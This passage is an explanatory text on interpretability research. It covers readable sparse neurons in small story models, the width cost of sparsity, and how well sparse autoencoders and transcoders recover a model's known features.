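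Descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. For a dense model of equal width, the accuracy was 67%, so the extra neurons explain only a small part of the improvement.

Researchers can also edit and trace these neurons. Given a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something, the model gives "eat" a 98% probability of being the next verb. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability, and removing them cuts the probability to a fifth. When the researchers reversed and amplified the activity of a neuron for hunger, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

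The price was much lower than for sparse weights. A dense model with an eighth as many neurons per layer predicted the stories equally well, so readability required about eight times the width. Across 35 versions of the model, the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is proportional to the width and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels this out. The formula comes from very small models and simple stories, so it is unclear whether the price would stay this low in a capable model.

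The researchers also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, as the theory of superposition predicts. This shows that compressing a readable code can mix many of its units into each neuron, but not that every dense model is a compressed version of a readable one.

### Extracting features after training

Companies have already trained their most capable models as dense networks, so many researchers try to recover readable features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expands a model's activations x into a much larger layer, keeps only a few of its units active and reconstructs the original activations from them:

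x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec.

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. An analyst can then label each unit by reading the passages that activate it. If this works, it turns a distributed code into something close to a factored localist one without changing the model.

The features an autoencoder learns are hard to check because nobody knows a dense model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues could check them in their sparse model, where each layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They gave the autoencoder the correct number of units and the correct K. It reconstructed the layer's output with an error of about 4%, but the cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one averaged 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activations accurately with features that the model doesn't have.

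If an engineer used such a feature to remove "wet paint" from a robot's activations, the edit could leave some information about the paint in place and alter information about other things.

A transcoder has a similar design but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it has to imitate what the layer does. In the same test, it had an error of 1% and a cosine similarity of 0.709, which is clearly better but still far from exact. Transcoders that span several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a small logical network with a known structure. The explanation then matches the network's behavior but hides how the network reached its answer, so it fails the tracing test.

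Analysts may not always need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to explain a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. This revises the common view that a dense model's neurons are useless for explaining it. But a behavior can depend on only a few neurons even if each of them also does unrelated things in other contexts, so an analyst still has to find out what each one contributes.
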